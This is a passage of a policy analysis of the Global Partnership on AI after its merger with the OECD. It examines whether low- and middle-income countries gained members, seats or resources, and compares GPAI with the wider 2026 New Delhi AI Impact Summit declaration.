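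The six non-OECD members were Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. They went from six of GPAI's 28 countries to six of 44, because every country the merger added was an OECD member. Brookings judged the new membership "diverse enough" to avoid the charge that it lacked inclusivity. That judgement is hard to accept as it stands, since the merger brought in no country from outside the two organisations. Consensus lets a small group block decisions it opposes, but does not help it win support for spending or new projects.

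The loss of the reserved seat was a smaller but telling change. Under the GPAI concept note, the governments on GPAI's Steering Committee joined those leading the OECD's working party on AI in a single Steering Group for the rest of 2024. Of its sixteen government members, only India and Serbia were outside the OECD. Senegal is not on the list, although press reports had it joining GPAI's committee in December 2023, and the note does not explain the omission. At least on paper, the only African member thus had no place in the group that prepared the agenda, and the new rules did not guarantee a place to any developing country.

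On these terms, the merger addressed GPAI's financial problem well but did little to solve the problem India had raised. It secured legal equality for the developing countries that were already members, but gave them no new allies from outside the OECD and no resources of their own.

### The handover to Serbia

On 7 March, the day the Executive Council chose the OECD, President Aleksandar Vučić announced that Serbia would spend three years in the chair, leading in the second, as Tanjug's *Vucic: Serbia to chair GPAI* (2024) reported. The merger replaced this rotation. From 2025 the Plenary would choose a chair or co-chairs each year, and Serbia would share the post with a country the Plenary selected. In July, ministers still welcomed Serbia's election as Lead Chair for 2024–25, but Serbia served as co-chair with the Slovak Republic.

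Under the concept note's separate arrangement for the rest of 2024, India would co-chair the Plenary with the Slovak Republic, which headed the OECD's working party on AI, and Serbia would chair the Council at the end of the year. The first Plenary met in Paris on 12 and 13 November. The Belgrade Declaration (GPAI, 2024), published after the December summit, credits India and the Slovak Republic with leading the year's work, so they probably presided as planned. Neither the declaration nor the summary record of the Belgrade Council names the people or countries that chaired the Paris sessions.

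At that first meeting, the Secretariat presented a draft plan for 2025 with around 20 projects. Some OECD countries raised concerns about how members would adopt the plan and how quickly the work would follow. Members postponed the final version to allow more consultation, according to the *Report on Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2024) by NICT, the Japanese institute that runs the Tokyo support centre. Any member could have asked for the same delay, but the first governments known to have slowed the new partnership were OECD countries.

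Serbia then hosted the summit in Belgrade on 3 and 4 December. NITRA's *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit opened in Belgrade* (2024), from the Serbian science ministry, says Serbia took over the presidency from India. Prasada spoke at the Council as the 2024 chair's representative. In the declaration, ministers acknowledged India's efforts to bring members and experts closer and to make GPAI more visible, including through online meetings.

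A participant suggested that the Belgrade text cite UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed in New Delhi five months earlier. According to the summary record (GPAI, 2025), Begović, the chair, replied that members did not fully agree on including it. The text cites the OECD's principles but not UNESCO's Recommendation, although UNESCO has far more developing countries among its members.

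## Developing countries in the partnership after the merger

GPAI's ministers promised in December 2023 and again in July 2024 to diversify the partnership's membership, with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries. The partnership has since grown from 28 countries and the European Union to 46 countries and the European Union. Of the 18 new member countries, only Colombia is low or middle-income by the World Bank's current classification.

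### Who joined

The 28 countries appear on GPAI's list from just before the merger. The merger added 16 more, all of them OECD members. Thirteen are European: Austria, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia and Switzerland. The other three are Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, according to the OECD, whose member list shows no later additions.

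The World Bank groups economies by national income per person. In its 2026 fiscal year, it counted those above $13,935 as high-income. Six countries moved up a group in July 2026, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026), but none belongs to GPAI. The table uses the current groups for all three dates.

| Member countries, without the EU | December 2023 | July 2024 | Since February 2026 |
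|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 21 | 36 | 38 |
| Upper-middle-income | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Lower-middle-income | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Low-income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 44 | 46 |
| In Africa | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The upper-middle-income members are Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, Serbia and Türkiye. India and Senegal are the only members from the World Bank's two lowest income groups, which contained 75 economies in fiscal 2026. Low and middle-income countries made up a quarter of the membership before the merger and make up about a sixth now. Costa Rica was still an upper-middle-income country at the time of the merger in July 2024, and BusinessWorld reported its later move into the high-income group. If it is counted as middle-income, the share after the merger was about a fifth, still lower than before.

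India's record looks better when members are counted by region. The number of Latin American members doubled from three to six, and Saudi Arabia became the first Arab member. But Senegal is still the only member among Africa's 54 countries. Firstpost's government sources had also expected GPAI to have 65 member countries by February 2025, but it had 44 that month and added two a year later.

### What joining requires

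When the OECD (2024) announced the merger, it said the partnership aimed to welcome "developing and emerging economies" that were committed to its Recommendation on AI. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* sets out what a new member must do:

- adhere to the Recommendation
- show that it already takes an active part in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights, at home and abroad
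- be able to nominate experts who know enough about AI to inform the partnership's work
- pay EUR 20,000 a year.

A government that wants to join starts by emailing the Secretariat, which makes a preliminary check and may invite it to fill in an application form. Existing members see the form as submitted and decide by consensus. The applicant may attend meetings while it waits, and if it succeeds, it exchanges letters with the OECD. Countries can now apply at any time, an improvement on the yearly rounds GPAI used in 2023, but members have no deadline for deciding.

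The fee is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since EUR 20,000 is a small sum even for a poor government. Staff time probably costs more, since a member has to prepare for at least two Plenary meetings a year and comment on draft reports. Delegates can attend the Plenary remotely, which saves on travel.

The requirements for a record and for experts are harder for poorer countries to meet. A government that has yet to write its first AI policy might gain most from the partnership, but it has little to show in an application. The OECD's published conditions encourage new countries to join but omit the allowances that GPAI's 2022 rules made for under-represented regions.

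The requirement to adhere to the Recommendation may exclude the most countries. Most of Africa and the Asia-Pacific do not adhere to the OECD's principles, according to *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA. Disagreement with the principles is probably not the only reason, since the G20, which includes India, Indonesia and South Africa, drew its own AI principles from the OECD's in 2019. Some governments may be reluctant to adhere to an instrument of an organisation they do not belong to. Existing members did not have to make that choice at the merger, because under GPAI's concept note, those that had endorsed only the principles in GPAI's own annex also qualified.

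An applicant that meets every other condition can still fail for lack of consensus. The conditions do not show whether poorer countries have applied and failed or have never applied. Non-members can still take part in a limited way. Under the concept note, the Plenary can admit them as observers, and the Council can invite them to ministerial discussions on particular themes. Members decide which non-members to include, and those non-members cannot vote.

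The main defence of these conditions is that GPAI was designed for countries with shared values. Its founders presented it as a democratic project, and in the Belgrade Declaration of December 2024, GPAI's ministers reaffirmed individual liberty, democracy, the rule of law and human rights as their core values. On this view, governments that already agree on principles can spend their meetings on practical work, while the United Nations provides a forum for all countries.

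The defence has been harder to sustain since February 2026, when the members admitted Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. Democratic values do not easily explain why Saudi Arabia is a member and Ghana and Kenya are not, though those two may not have applied. The membership conditions are narrower than the declaration's values, because they require adherence to the Recommendation and a record grounded in human rights but do not require an applicant to be a democracy.

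### The 118 countries outside

In September 2024, two months after the merger, a UN advisory body published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which counted the countries that were party to seven international AI initiatives outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, GPAI's ministerial declaration of 2022, a G7 ministers' statement of 2023, the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial declaration of 2024 and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention. The seven members of the G7 were party to all of them, and 118 countries were party to none.

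| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |

The figure of seven partly reflects the choice of initiatives, because no country outside the G7 could join a G7 statement. The figure of 118 depends less on that choice, because it excludes any country that took part in even one initiative, and the total would be the same without the G7 statement. However, the advisory body left out UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, so it was measuring absence from smaller groupings. Many of the 118 had taken part in AI diplomacy at the UN.

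GPAI's growth has not reduced the number of countries outside all seven initiatives, because all 18 newcomers took part in at least one before they joined. The 16 countries that came in with the merger were OECD members, so the advisory body had already counted them under the OECD principles. It had also counted Saudi Arabia through the G20. Malta belongs to the Western group, where every country took part in at least one initiative.

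*The good, the not so good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint for AI*, a Brookings response to a draft of the UN report, disputes that the count reveals a problem, arguing that the G7 countries naturally took the lead because AI had advanced furthest there. This reasonably explains who started these initiatives, but it is a less persuasive reason for other countries to stay outside them, since countries that mostly import AI systems also have to live with the standards built into them.

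### The Council's meeting of February 2026

GPAI's ministers met again in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during the week of India's AI Impact Summit, a much larger event in the series that began at Bletchley. MeitY hosted the meeting. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, and Bae Kyunghoon, Korea's deputy prime minister, co-chaired it.

The OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026), a summary of the discussion, treats the arrival of Malta and Saudi Arabia as evidence of growing interest in the partnership. It describes expansion "on the basis of shared values" as an important objective that will bring in diverse national and regional perspectives. It does not include the particular focus on low and middle-income countries found in both New Delhi ministerial declarations, though it is a less formal text than they are. The latest declaration listed in the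 OECD's *GPAI Declarations* is from Belgrade.

Agriculture, which became a GPAI priority under the 2023 Declaration, is still in the work plan. Ministers listed a project to examine how AI is changing farming and other priority sectors. On the day of the Council meeting, the OECD and the Dutch government also held an event on AI and food systems, according to the OECD's *Turning AI ambition into action*. The subject has remained on the agenda after India's year as Lead Chair and has the support of a wealthy country, but the planned project is a study, with no commitment to provide farmers with a particular tool or service.

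The AI Policy Toolkit does more for countries outside the partnership. It helps a government map its existing AI policies, choose priorities and find examples from other countries. Ministers wanted the OECD to develop it with countries and regions beyond GPAI's membership. The OECD's *From dialogue to delivery* (November 2026) describes how this worked in Southeast Asia. Officials from the region tried the toolkit at workshops in Bangkok in 2025 and 2026. They asked how it could go beyond finding gaps in their policies and help them coordinate ministries and decide which measures to take first. Japan and the United Kingdom supported the OECD's work in the region.

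Singapore is the only Southeast Asian member of GPAI, so the workshops gave the region's other governments some influence over a GPAI product, but no say in the budget or in which projects came next. The toolkit might eventually help some of them join, since it is meant to align national policies with the OECD principles and could help a government build the record an applicant needs.

India's proposal on computing power has fared worst. None of the key projects in the summary would share computing power, pay for it or negotiate access to it. The closest is a plan for live data on AI computing capacity. Such data could support an argument for sharing by showing how unequal the supply is between countries, but India asked in 2023 for access to the computing power itself.

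No later Council meeting appears to have taken place by early December 2026.

### A declaration with nearly twice the reach

The AI Impact Summit produced its own declaration that week. Published counts of its supporters vary, partly because countries kept signing after the summit. MeitY counted 88 countries and organisations on 21 February and 91 after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the European Union. The official list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

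Of those 90 countries, 41 are low- or middle-income under the World Bank's classification, counting Ethiopia, which the bank has temporarily left unclassified. GPAI has eight such members. Twelve of the signatories are African, and three of those, Gambia, Mozambique and Rwanda, are low-income. All of GPAI's member countries signed except Argentina and Türkiye. India thus drew signatures from 46 countries outside the partnership, equal to the number of member countries.

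Signing the declaration was much easier than joining GPAI. Signatories pay no fee, face no entry test, and mostly "take note of" voluntary schemes. The declaration does not mention human rights, which made it easier for China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar and Russia to sign alongside the G7. But signatories received no vote, budget or regular meeting. Kenya, which signed but is not a GPAI member, gained no power comparable to Senegal's ability to block a GPAI decision.

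Computing power is more prominent in this text than in GPAI's work plan. The signatories recognise the importance of affordable access to AI resources and note a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, meant to promote it. But the charter is voluntary too, and only 25 countries and organisations had endorsed it by the end of April, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026).

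### Assessments of India's role

Singh, Bharadwaj and their co-authors at the think tank Carnegie India regard the summit as proof that a country from the Global South can set the terms of a major discussion on technology and win broad support for them. Earlier summits had concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced models. The New Delhi summit made the spread of useful AI to poorer populations a central subject, and Singh and colleagues expect later hosts to find that hard to reverse. They also point out that the United States and the United Kingdom signed in New Delhi after refusing to sign the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier. Their main doubt is whether governments will use the new platforms.

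The South Centre is also favourable, crediting the summit with putting developing countries' concerns at the core of the discussion and giving them a place to be heard by world leaders.

The African think tank Research ICT Africa is more sceptical in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty*. It accepts that the signatories were more representative than before, but calls their commitments minimal and "operationally thin". The declaration offered little on how to close gaps in infrastructure, computing power or capital, and the summit formed no new coalition of middle powers. The earlier meetings in Britain and Seoul had at least led governments to set up AI safety institutes.

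Sceptics and supporters of India both find that the agenda widened but the arrangements for carrying it out are weak. They disagree about how much the agenda is worth on its own. The sceptics have the better case on resources, since neither GPAI nor the declaration obliges anyone to supply computing power. India's supporters are right that it assembled a far broader group than GPAI ever had. That is evidence that India can bring developing countries together, but weaker evidence that it speaks for them, because 42 of Africa's 54 countries, including Nigeria and South Africa, are not on the list.

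The praise is also largely for the summit, where India was the host and could choose the themes, whereas in GPAI it needed the agreement of every other member. For the next steps, the South Centre looks to the UN, where GPAI's entry conditions do not apply, and places its hopes in a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a 40-member scientific panel. The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two a week before the Council met in New Delhi. The UN secretary-general visited the city in the week of that meeting and called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries obtain skills, data and affordable computing power.
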